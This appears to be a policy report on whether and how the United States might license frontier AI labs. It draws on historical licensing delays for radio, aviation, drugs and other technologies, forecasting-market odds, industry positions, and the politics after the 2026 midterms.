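The agency could reduce its workload by treating closely related models as a family, reviewing the first in full and checking only what had changed in the others. The 737 MAX shows the danger of this approach, because Boeing had it certified as an amended version of a much older aircraft. The agency could require a full review whenever a model scored substantially higher on a test of dangerous abilities or had weaker safeguards.

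They could also let a lab with an entity licence release minor variants without waiting, as long as it filed the test results and accepted later inspections. This would suit frequent releases better than a separate 45-day wait for each one, though it would depend heavily on the lab's honesty.

### Large labs, captured officials and scarce experts

Licensing could protect the largest labs from competition. If an application costs $10 million, a lab that spends $5 billion a year on AI will pay 0.2% of its budget, whereas one that spends $50 million will pay 20%. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies for smaller firms, and Guha and colleagues also recognise the problem. *Certified Safe* considers the problem fairly minor because few companies would reach the threshold.

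That reply works for a threshold of 10^26 operations but is weaker at 10^25, where a training run might cost $14 million. Anthropic's proposal avoids much of the problem by applying the lower threshold only to large developers, but it would leave out a small lab with a dangerous model. Congress could use tiers, as *Certified Safe* suggests. A small lab would only have to report its training run unless the model failed a capability test.

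Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, is harder to prevent. An AI agency would deal with only a few large companies, and its staff might hope to work for them later. If it charged fees, it could also depend on them for much of its budget. The FDA, for example, got $2.4 billion of its $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety from fees in 2024.

To reduce the risk of the labs capturing the licensing agency, Congress could fund it from general taxation and require it to assign evaluators at random and publish reasons for every decision. These measures would not rule out capture, but the largest labs already have influence without a licensing regime. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have commented on the White House's review framework, which is unpublished, whereas the rules in a statute would at least be public.

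The shortage of experts is a more immediate obstacle. According to *Certified Safe*, government employs about 15% of American workers but only about 5% of people with doctorates in AI. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,400 engineers, inspectors and other staff.

An AI agency could probably manage with fewer staff. If ten people examined each model for 45 days, the 17 models in the earlier example would keep about 170 people busy. Each review would take around 2,600 staff hours, about a hundredth of the hours the NRC spent reviewing NuScale's reactor. The agency could also hire academics for particular cases and automate many of the tests.

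Finding 170 people able to challenge a frontier lab's best researchers would still be difficult, especially at government salaries. If Congress required a licence without funding these hires, officials would have to approve models they didn't understand or hold up models that were safe. Phasing in the law would help. The agency could begin with security inspections, for which suitable experts already exist, and add decisions about models as it recruited and trained more people.

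### Open weights and competition with China

The public could lose a great deal if open-weight models required a licence, because researchers and small companies use them without depending on a large lab. Hiscott and Hendrycks describe an open letter from the summer of 2026 on the importance of these models. Approval would also be harder to get, because users can remove the safeguards, so a lab could not pass by improving its filters.

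Supporters of licensing can reply that the decision before release matters most for these models, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Refusing a license makes sense only if the model would add something dangerous to what people can already download. If a foreign developer has published an equally capable model, blocking the American one achieves little. Senator Romney's bill would have compared each model with what people could do without it. A suitable rule would do the same, and would include other publicly available models in the comparison. Most open models would probably pass, and the legally risky refusals would be rare.

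The objection about China is that American labs would have to wait for permission while Chinese labs kept working. How serious this is depends on whether the agency can review several of a lab's models at once. If it can, each model would reach the public 45 days late, but the lab could still release a new one every 16 days, so the delay wouldn't grow. If the agency reviewed them one at a time, the lab could release only about eight a year, compared with about 23 at its previous pace. A statute could prevent this by giving each application its own deadline.

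Licensing could also protect part of the American lead. A foreign government that stole a model's weights would immediately gain what the lab had spent months and perhaps billions of dollars developing. A development licence could require security that would make such a theft much harder. *Certified Safe* treats this protection as one of the main reasons to regulate before training.

These replies don't remove the conflict between speed and safety. Under a deployment licence, a lab could keep using its new model for research during the review, so the delay would do little to slow its progress. But the licence would not control that internal use. Congress could close this gap by requiring permission for internal use too, but then a slow agency could hold back the lab's research as well as its sales.

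Some American lab leaders now want to slow down in certain circumstances. Pachocki's limits would delay stronger models until safety work caught up, and Amodei's principles include a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves. Kaplan considers human oversight of such self-improvement essential. Their support weakens the claim that every delay harms the United States, but American limits would not bind Chinese labs. Unless China accepted similar limits, a short review with a firm deadline would be much easier to justify on competitive grounds than an open-ended power to stop training.

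## How long the United States took to license earlier technologies

Officials had usually been asking Congress for a licensing law for years before an event made opposition hard to sustain. For seven technologies that Congress licensed, the first licensing statute came between 2 and 71 years after the first commercial or hazardous use, with a median of 13 years. The median depends heavily on the starting date chosen for each technology, and it leaves out technologies that Congress never licensed.

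### Seven technologies and eleven statutes

The years below are differences between calendar years. The months run from the event to the president's signature.

| Technology | First commercial or hazardous use | Triggering event | Statute | Years from first use | Months from event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Marconi reports a yacht race by wireless, 1899 | *Titanic* sinks, April 1912 | Radio Act, August 1912 | 13 | 4 |
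| Radio | As above | Court rules against the Commerce Department, April 1926 | Radio Act, February 1927 | 28 | 10 |
| Aviation | First scheduled airline flight, 1914 | Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashes, September 1925 | Air Commerce Act, May 1926 | 12 | 9 |
| Nuclear power | First reactor, 1942 | Atomic bombing of Japan, August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 | 4 | 12 |
| Nuclear power | As above | Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, December 1953 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1954 | 12 | 9 |
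| Drugs | Aspirin goes on sale, 1899 | Elixir sulfanilamide deaths, October 1937 | Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, June 1938 | 39 | 8 |
| Drugs | As above | News of thalidomide birth defects, July 1962 | Drug Amendments, October 1962 | 63 | 3 |
| Medical devices | Implanted heart valves and pacemakers, 1960 | Dalkon Shield sales stop, June 1974 | Medical Device Amendments, May 1976 | 16 | 23 |
| Space launch | First private rocket reaches space, September 1982 | The same flight | Commercial Space Launch Act, October 1984 | 2 | 26 |
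| Select agents | A national collection starts supplying microbes, 1925 | Man buys plague bacteria by post, May 1995 | Antiterrorism Act, April 1996 | 71 | 11 |
| Select agents | As above | Anthrax letters, October 2001 | Bioterrorism Act, June 2002 | 77 | 8 |

Some of the first statutes did not create full licensing systems. The Radio Act of 1912 required officials to grant every valid application. The 1946 nuclear law created what the NRC's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* calls a "virtual government monopoly", so companies could not apply for licences until 1954. The 1996 law on pathogens covered only transfers between laboratories until Congress extended it to possession in 2002. Counting to the first law that let officials refuse a private applicant raises the median from 13 years to 16.

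The start date matters much more. Counting from the invention or discovery gives very long delays. Counting from the particular product or practice that alarmed people gives very short ones:

| Years to first statute, counted from | Radio | Aviation | Nuclear | Drugs | Devices | Space | Select agents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invention or discovery | 16 | 23 | 8 | 69 | 80 | 58 | 120 | 58 |
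| First commercial or hazardous use | 13 | 12 | 4 | 39 | 16 | 2 | 71 | 13 |
| The use that caused alarm | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The first row starts with Marconi's 1896 patent, the Wright brothers' 1903 flight, the discovery of fission in 1938, the first synthetic sedative in 1869, medical X-rays in 1896, Goddard's 1926 rocket and Koch's work on anthrax in 1876. The last row starts with the crowded airwaves of 1902, private airmail contracts in 1925, the atomic bombs of 1945, the 1937 elixir, the Dalkon Shield's launch in 1971, the 1982 rocket and the 1995 purchase of plague bacteria. Other starting points would be just as reasonable. For radio, *Inventing American Broadcasting* (Douglas 1987) begins with the yacht race of 1899, but there were too few stations to interfere much with one another until a few years later.

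Whether AI licensing looks overdue, early or on schedule depends on which event the count starts from. In December 2026, the United States still had no AI licensing statute, 70 years after the workshop that named the field, six years after OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, and eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

### The elixir that rewrote the drug bill

In 1937 an American company could legally sell a medicine without testing whether it was poisonous. In 1933 reformers had introduced a bill to replace the old drug law. To win support, the FDA assembled an exhibit of harmful and useless products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. A reporter named the exhibit "The American Chamber of Horrors", according to the FDA's *Part II*, but the bill still stalled in Congress for five years.

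*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how the wait ended. A salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, which worked well against streptococcal infections. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments.

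Doctors in Tulsa reported the first deaths to the American Medical Association on 11 October. Nearly all of the FDA's 239 field inspectors and chemists then searched for the drug and recovered all but about six gallons of the 240 that Massengill had made. Those six gallons killed 105 people, by the count in *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug*. The FDA could seize the rest only because the name "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no legal ground to act.

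The deaths sped up the bill and also changed it. Congress added a section requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. This section made the 1938 Act a licensing law. Without the elixir, Congress might have passed a better labelling law instead.

Earlier deaths had not had this effect. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA, pointed out that another new drug, dinitrophenol, had killed and blinded people for years and was still doing so. The elixir's victims died within weeks, many were children, and everyone could trace the harm to one bottle. These facts probably explain the elixir's effect better than the number of deaths does.

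### The Titanic and a licence nobody could refuse

By 1904, the American government wanted to control radio. It signed an international treaty on wireless in Berlin in 1906, but radio companies persuaded the Senate not to ratify it. One of the companies told a House hearing in 1910, "All that we ask is to be let alone" (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*).

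An earlier shipwreck had produced a much weaker law. In January 1909 the liner *Republic* collided with another ship off Nantucket. Its radio operator called for help, and rescuers saved nearly everyone. Congress responded in 1910 by requiring large passenger ships to carry a radio and one operator. The law increased the number of transmitters in use but did not regulate how they were used.

Foreign pressure did more to break the deadlock. In late 1911 the treaty's members withdrew their invitation to the United States to attend the next radio conference. The Senate took up the treaty again within months and ratified it on 3 April 1912. A bill to carry out the treaty by licensing stations and operators had already left its Senate subcommittee when the *Titanic* sank on 15 April.

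The next day President Taft met officials and representatives of the wireless companies at a White House meeting he had arranged some time before. The New York Herald's *President Moves to Stop Mob Rule of Wireless* (1912) reported that they saw no need to discuss whether to regulate. So many amateurs and companies had been transmitting at once that newspapers reported the *Titanic* was steaming towards Halifax hours after it sank. Taft had received about a hundred messages while trying to learn the fate of his military aide, who was on board, and could trust few of them. He signed the Radio Act on 13 August.

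Howeth says the disaster "insured [the Act's] final enactment" but did not cause the Act, as is commonly believed, and the dates support him. The licence also had little to do with why so many passengers died. A ship less than 20 miles away might have saved many of them, but its only radio operator had gone off duty after 16 hours. A separate law in July addressed this gap in radio cover by requiring two operators.

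The government had no power to refuse the new licence, a serious flaw that became obvious when broadcasting took off in 1922. Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, tried to deny one to a company whose signals would interfere with others. An appeals court ruled in 1923 that he had to issue it, as Bethel University's *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co., Inc* explains, and in 1926 another court found that he couldn't enforce a station's assigned frequency and hours either. By July 1926 the department clearly could not withhold licences at all, according to the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences' *February 1927*. Stations broadcast on whatever frequencies they liked until Congress passed a new Radio Act the following February. The act created a commission that could refuse applicants and had to fit 732 stations onto 89 wavelengths.

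### An industry that asked for licences

The federal government began licensing aviation partly because airlines wanted it to. Ten years after the first scheduled service opened across Tampa Bay in 1914, the public still distrusted flying, and airlines could not get liability insurance. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, many of the industry's leaders believed that federal rules would give passengers confidence. Hoover called aviation "the only industry that favors it be regulated by the government". Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, considers this not quite accurate, since the industry was divided and often couldn't agree on what to ask for.

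Congress acted slowly even though the industry supported licensing. President Wilson proposed licensing pilots in 1919, and several bills failed after that. Some members feared that federal rules would take power from the states, and others suspected the aircraft makers of wasting public money during the First World War.

The Kelly Act of 1925 changed the politics of aviation by letting private airlines carry the mail, which attracted large investors. That September, the Navy airship *Shenandoah* crashed in a storm. Billy Mitchell, an Army general, publicly accused the government of criminal neglect, and his allies in Congress wanted a single department for all civil and military aviation. President Coolidge thought that unnecessary and expensive, and the crash mattered mainly because it made such a law more likely. To prevent this, he appointed a board under his friend Dwight Morrow, a banker,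 which heard 99 witnesses and reported in little more than a month. The Senate passed a bill in December, and Coolidge signed the final version on 20 May 1926.

The hardest question, which also divides today's supporters of AI legislation, was how far federal power should reach inside a state. Congress settled it by requiring federal licences only for interstate and international flying while applying federal traffic rules to everyone using the airways. The first regulations came out on 31 December 1926. Pilots, mechanics and aircraft owners who applied by the following May could keep working until July while officials considered their applications, according to FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. A new AI licence would need a similar arrangement for models already on the market.

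Rocket companies had a different reason to welcome a licence. Before Space Services could launch its Conestoga rocket from Texas in 1982, it had to deal with 18 agencies and 22 federal statutes, according to the FAA. The 1984 law put one department in charge. President Reagan presented it as a sign that the government supported private launches (Reagan Library, 1984).

AI labs have less to gain from licensing than either industry. They have found many customers without government approval, and they don't face many overlapping federal permit requirements. The closest equivalent benefit would be relief from differing state laws, which Congress could grant without creating a licence.

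### When deaths did not hurry Congress

The number of deaths is a poor guide to how fast Congress acts. In 1970 a government committee found reports of 10,000 injuries from medical devices over ten years, 751 of them fatal, according to *FDA Regulatory Programs* in MD+DI, a trade magazine for device makers. Congress took six more years to pass a law. In 1995 a former member of the Aryan Nations, a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail order. The bacteria harmed nobody, but Congress acted within a year. The anthrax letters killed five people and made 17 others ill, and Congress passed a stronger law eight months later.

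Part of the difference is that the device deaths came to light through a search of medical literature, whereas the letters were a crime that frightened the whole country. According to MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation*, Congress had also dropped devices from the 1962 drug bill to concentrate on thalidomide, expecting to return to them the next year. Passing a device law took another 14 years. The scandal over the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to thousands of injuries, eventually helped the law pass, but Congress had been considering device bills before the scandal broke.

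### Technologies without a lasting licence

Genetic engineering shows how a field can avoid licensing by regulating itself early. Scientists first spliced DNA from different organisms in the early 1970s, and some worried they might create a new disease. They paused the riskiest experiments, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to agree on precautions, and helped the National Institutes of Health (NIH) write guidelines the next year. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding. Private companies had no NIH funding to lose, but most said they would comply. Members of Congress proposed more than a dozen bills to make the rules binding on everyone, but none passed. No accident happened, and the NIH soon relaxed its guidelines. Guidelines enforced through funding would have less effect on AI labs, because they don't depend on federal research grants.

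During the Cold War the government classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it, although Americans could use it freely at home. In the 1990s software firms sold a weak version abroad, with keys 40 binary digits long. That allows 2^40, or about a trillion, possible keys, and in 1995 a researcher in France found one in eight days by trying them on idle computers. The licensing requirement failed largely because it stopped American companies from selling strong encryption that foreigners could buy from other firms or copy over the internet. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

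The United States has not required social media companies to hold a licence in more than 20 years, despite repeated scandals and hearings. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed a commission that would license the largest platforms, but their bill did not pass. Parents, privacy campaigners and conservatives who complain of censorship all want action on the platforms but disagree about what it should be. The First Amendment also limits any rule about what users may post.

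From 2007 until the programme expired in 2023, the Department of Homeland Security had to approve a security plan for each high-risk chemical plant, and it could order a plant that broke the rules to close. Congress had to renew the programme periodically. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but an objection in the Senate blocked the bill two days before the deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Expiration Notice* (2023) reported that the expiry freed about 3,300 plants from the rules. An expiry date makes a bill easier to pass, but it also lets a few senators end the programme later by blocking its renewal. The Hawley–Blumenthal testing programme for AI would have the same weakness after seven years.

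### What the base rate is worth

The first table includes only technologies that got a statute. It leaves out those that never got one or are still waiting, so it can't give a reliable estimate of the usual delay. The triggering events have the same problem. They preceded a statute by a median of nine months, but historians call them triggers because a statute followed, and nobody lists the dinitrophenol deaths among them.

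One way to correct for this is to count the years in which a technology went without a licence, whether or not it eventually got one. The annual hazard, meaning the chance of adoption in a given year if it hasn't happened before, is roughly the number of licences divided by those years. The seven technologies waited 157 years between them for their first statute:

7 ÷ 157 ≈ 4.5% a year

Now add genetic engineering research from 1973, encryption from 1977, when the government adopted its first public standard, and social media from Facebook's launch in 2004. Up to 2026 these contribute 53, 49 and 22 years without a general domestic licence:

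7 ÷ (157 + 53 + 49 + 22) ≈ 2.5% a year

Over ten years, the first rate gives a 37% chance of licensing and the second gives 22%. Even the second is probably too high for an average technology, because many others were never licensed either. Adding 20 of these to the calculation, each unlicensed for 30 years, would cut the rate to 0.8% a year, or about 8% over ten years. Nobody has a complete list of the technologies that Congress might have licensed, so this method can't produce a single estimate.

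Assuming a constant rate is also misleading because the chance of a licensing law changes over time. For most of the time before 1938, Congress was very unlikely to require approval for drugs. The chance rose once a reform bill was pending, and rose again after a drug killed people. Several AI licensing bills have already been written and some are in committee, so the chance of licensing in any year should be higher than the average for technologies that nobody was yet trying to license. An AI disaster that the public could easily understand would raise it further, though Congress may respond with something milder than licensing, as it did after the *Republic* collision. On the other hand, AI shares features with the technologies that escaped licensing. Like encryption, it is software that people abroad can copy or build for themselves, and like social media, it produces speech.

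The history is more useful for guessing what a first AI licence would look like. Congress had to strengthen its first law on radio after 15 years, on drugs after 24 and on pathogens after six. Each law lacked a power that officials later needed, such as the power to refuse an application.

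## Forecasts of adoption by 2030, 2040 and 2050

Forecasters have asked since at least 2023 whether the United States will introduce a compulsory licensing scheme for AI labs by 2030 or by 2040, but no forecasting site or expert panel appears to have published a probability for either date, or for 2050. The existing numerical forecasts have earlier deadlines and few participants, and most concern something slightly different from a licence. They also predate the export licence of June 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face and the November elections.

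### The published forecasts

The forecasting question closest to this topic is *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) on Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' predictions. It opened the day after OpenAI's Sam Altman asked Congress to license powerful AI. Manifold, a site where people bet mainly with play money, ran a market with the same title. A later Manifold market, *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models*, is about 2028.

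Other questions are broader. Metaculus has one on mandatory safety checks, and a related question, *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (Metaculus, 2025), shows its community prediction in August 2025. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covers any safety law that could stop a lab from training or deploying a model. ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* (2026) records a price from Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money.

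| Question | Source | Date | Probability | Participants | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training licence before 2026 | Metaculus | October 2024 | 10% | 43 | A federal or Californian licence |
| Same | Metaculus | Autumn 2025 | 0.1% | 47 | Same |
| Same | Manifold | June 2025 | 21% | About 20 | Same |
| Licence to develop frontier models by 2028 | Manifold | February 2026 | 49% | About 21 | Any US "policy" that requires one |
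| Same | Manifold | April 2026 | 44% | About 22 | Same |
| Mandatory safety checks before 20 January 2029 | Metaculus | August 2025 | 35% | Not given | A federal law, regulation or executive order |
| National safety law before 2031 | Manifold | December 2025 | 71% | About 4 | Compulsory evaluation or licensing; some executive orders count |
| AI regulation becomes law by 1 January 2027 | ClearMarket | 3 June 2026 | 17% | Not given; $7,123 traded | A statute that limits creation, training, uses or exports |

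The Metaculus forecast fell from 10% to 0.1% mostly because time was running out. By autumn 2025, the deadline was weeks away and no licensing bill was close to passing. Forecasters could have lowered this estimate even while growing more confident that a licensing requirement would be adopted by 2030.

Manifold's figures deserve less weight. In September 2024 Manifold traders gave 24% to a training licence by the end of 2025, and they had barely lowered that nine months later. Their probabilities for a national safety law were inconsistent. They gave 69% to a law before 2029 but only 66% to one before 2030, although any law that met the earlier deadline would also meet the later one. With less than a month left in 2025, they also gave 34% to a law before 2026. Manifold's *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* stood at 38% in November 2025, with about six traders, and Congress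 has still passed no such law. A few traders seem to have overestimated how fast Congress acts, and hardly anyone bet enough against them to correct the price.

Forecasts on the two sites also differ. Manifold traders gave federal testing requirements for frontier models an 82% chance by 2028, while Metaculus forecasters gave mandatory safety checks a 35% chance by January 2029. News doesn't explain the gap, because Manifold's figure was the same in September 2024 and April 2026. Manifold traders even gave a licence a higher chance than Metaculus forecasters gave safety checks, although almost any licence would involve checks.

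There are few expert forecasts to compare with these numbers. In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, held a workshop for about 20 specialists and professional forecasters. Its aim was to find the policies that would most reduce the risk from AI by 2030, not to predict which ones Congress would adopt. On average, only five or six people answered each question, and the organisers warned against treating the results as authoritative.

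Forecasts that extend past 2030 concern events other than compulsory licensing. Metaculus' *Will US government forbid an AI training run outside the US* runs to 2038, and the 17.5% probability it showed in December 2024 came from two forecasters.

### What would count as a licence

Someone who expects a strong federal law could still answer "no" to a question about a licence. The same event can satisfy one definition and fail another:

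| Event | A licence to train, in federal or Californian law | Any federal licence | Any federal power to block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The export licence of June 2026 | No | Yes, for 18 days | Yes, for foreign access |
| A presidential order requiring approval before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| A federal statute requiring approval before release | No | Yes | Yes |
| A federal statute allowing emergency bans only | No | No | Yes |
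| A Californian statute requiring approval before training | Yes | No | No |

A fair test of adoption would require a general rule that covers every lab above some threshold and lets officials refuse permission. If any federal licence counted, adoption would already have happened in June 2026, but few people would call a brief restriction on one company's foreign users a licensing scheme for AI labs. That restriction is better evidence that officials will try to use a licensing power than that Congress will give them one.

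Counting executive orders makes the most difference to forecasts for the next few years, because a president can sign one without Congress. But a later president can revoke it, as Trump did with Biden's reporting rule. Under Manifold's question on a national safety law, an order counts only if it survives the first 100 days after the other party takes the White House. The 2026 forecasting contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten instead had a question about an AI safety "statute or executive order". Trump's June order might satisfy that wording on a loose reading, even though its framework is voluntary.

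Forecasters give much higher odds to measures that fall short of licensing. In January 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a training licence before 2026 about a 10% chance, but gave an 89% chance to a rule denying trained models to some foreign organisations (*Will the US restrict transfer of trained AI models before 2026?*). In October 2024, 44 forecasters on a Metaculus question by will_aldred and Lawrence, *Will the U.S. have passed legislation that requires cybersecurity around AI models*, gave an 83% chance of such a law before 2030. These forecasts are useful for predicting regulation in general, but they are not odds for a licence.

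The market with the most traders is also among the least informative about licensing. Struct's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* lists 597 traders on Polymarket, another betting exchange, as of June 2026. A law that only required human oversight of some AI systems would be enough for the market to resolve "yes".

Forecasters also need to know whether a law must be in force by the deadline or only signed. If the president signed a licensing statute in November 2030, the agency would still have to write its rules, so no lab would need a licence before 2031.

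### What the companies have asked for

The AI industry was divided over licensing even when Altman, the idea's most prominent supporter, was calling for it. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. Microsoft endorsed licences for highly capable models the same month, but in June Google urged the government to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a department for AI.

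Two years later Altman reversed his position, telling the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous" for the American lead in AI. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes a wider change, in which companies that had called themselves "pro-regulation" in 2023 came to treat regulation as an obstacle. They may have been sincere at first, since Chinese competitors had become stronger by the time they changed position and the new administration wanted fewer rules. But a company risked very little by supporting licensing in 2023, when no bill was close to passing, so a similar statement today should count for little until the company backs a specific legislative text.

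In 2026 the labs accepted some government control but did not call for licensing. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the White House's request but objected to making that process permanent. Anthropic asked for a law letting the government block unsafe models after the Commerce Department had taken two of Anthropic's models offline.

Anthropic's draft bill would give the government only a narrow power to block AI models. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the text, which Politico obtained in October. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, using the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for casualties and damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Private evaluators would register with the Commerce Department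 and report any such danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a lab would not need permission, and officials could stop it only by showing that disaster was close. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second claim would be true if the new limits also applied to the export powers that Commerce used in June. Anthropic called the policies sensible and said it had advocated them since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the company promised to revise the draft after an angry response from safety advocates.

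The episode makes early adoption of licensing look less likely, because the leading lab most associated with safety proposed an emergency veto instead. It also shows that a lab can no longer propose a weak bill without damaging its reputation.

### What voters and campaigners want

Polls find broad support for AI rules, but their questions rarely distinguish licensing from milder measures. When Gallup asked Americans in spring 2025 to choose between two government priorities, about 80% chose keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% chose developing AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Someone who chose the first answer might want nothing stricter than California's law.

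A 2024 survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation came closer to asking about licensing. It asked registered voters whether AI programs that make important decisions about people, for example in hiring or health care, should have to pass a government test before being used. About four in five said yes, including about three-quarters of Republicans. Respondents first read arguments for and against the idea, so their answers are more convincing than quick answers to an unfamiliar question. But the question was about finished applications and biased decisions, so the result is weak evidence about licences for training frontier models.

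Support in a poll also matters less if voters care more about other issues. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined AI with data centres, many of these voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but those votes were not about who should approve AI models.

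Campaigners who do focus on the models have mostly not asked for a licence. In their September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and 19 other organisations described advanced AI as a catastrophic and plausibly existential risk. They asked for binding standards and audits, and for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". The signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies. They called these demands a minimum, so some would probably welcome a licence, but such a broad coalition may have found standards and audits easier to agree on.

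### The next Congress and the president

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. According to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026), at least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands. The new majority will decide which bills reach a vote and choose committee chairs, so Ted Cruz will no longer chair the Senate committee that handles most AI bills.

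*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026), makes the clearest prediction since the election. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first few months of 2027. The bill would include tough standards, narrower preemption, and "mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models". Such a law would create a deployment licence, and perhaps a development licence, depending on when a lab had to seek approval. Hashim gives no probability and accepts that the outcome isn't guaranteed.

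The arithmetic is favourable but not comfortable. On the morning after the vote, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. Under current Senate rules, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so with 56 seats a united party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted, that would require:

- in the Senate, 67 − 56 = 11 Republicans
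- in the House, 290 − 261 = 29 Republicans

Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, stresses that Trump keeps his veto. Trump opposed regulation throughout the autumn negotiations. Hashim thinks the midterm defeat could change that, because Trump may blame the advisers who favoured the industry, and because AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Sponsors could also attach an AI bill to legislation the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. A veto would then block both, but negotiators often drop the most disputed parts of such packages.

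Campaign money is a weaker obstacle than it was. Gage calculates that AI-focused political groups spent $72.3 million on the midterms, of which $44.4 million came from groups that favour stricter rules. Groups on the other side included Leading the Future, which received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Two of the pro-regulation groups opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Some would have lost anyway in such a one-sided election, but members of Congress may attribute all the losses to the groups' opposition.

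The failure to regulate social media is the best reason to doubt that licensing will be adopted. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, pointed out that the arguments about social media after 2016 never produced meaningful federal regulation, and that regulation was largely left to judges and juries. He also warned that AI will be harder to regulate than data centres, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). As with social media, nearly everyone in Congress can agree that something is wrong before they agree on a remedy.

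Licensing is also difficult for Democrats because a law passed in 2027 would let Trump's appointees decide which models Americans may use, less than a year after officials imposed an unexplained licence on Anthropic. Some Democrats may prefer compulsory audits for now, or a licence under an agency that the president cannot easily direct. Others may wait for 2029. In the meantime, the new majority can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature, and Senator Ed Markey has jokingly suggested that there will be many. If the investigations turn up an alarming internal document, it could help a licensing bill more than further negotiation would.

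A licence by 2030 has two fairly distinct chances, one that depends on Trump and one that depends on his successor. If no law passes under Trump, the next president will have less than two years, from 20 January 2029 to the end of 2030, to sign one. A supportive president could sign a bill that Trump had vetoed. Most of the senators elected in 2026 will serve until January 2033, so part of the Democratic gain will outlast the 2028 election, but the whole House will be up for election again that year.

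### From a yearly chance to 2030, 2040 and 2050

Nobody has enough evidence to calculate a reliable yearly chance of licensing, but anyone who assumes one can work out what it implies. If the annual hazard is h, the chance of a licence within n years is:

1 − (1 − h)^n

The end of 2030 is four years after the end of 2026. At a hazard of 8%, the chance by then is 1 − 0.92^4, or about 28%. Three assumed rates give:

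| Annual hazard | By the end of 2030 | By the end of 2040 | By the end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 35% | 52% |
| 8% | 28% | 69% | 86% |
| 15% | 48% | 90% | 98% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. The lowest rate lies within the range of 0.8% to 4.5% suggested by the history of earlier technologies. The published forecasts imply higher ones. Metaculus gave mandatory safety checks 35% over about 3.4 years, which corresponds to a yearly rate of:

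1 − 0.65^(1/3.4) ≈ 12%

In October 2024, Metaculus put the chance of a training licence at 10%, which implies about 8% a year. Manifold's 44% in April 2026 implies 29% a year if "by 2028" means by the start of that year, and 19% if it means by the end. "By 2030" is similarly ambiguous. With an annual chance of 15%, the chance of a licence is 39% by the start of 2030 and 48% by the end.

A constant hazard is doubtful, above all because elections, accidents and new presidents will change it. Take an invented path in which the chance is 15% in 2027, while the new majority is fresh, 5% in the election year of 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 3% in every later year. The chance by the end of 2030 is:

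1 − (0.85 × 0.95 × 0.88 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

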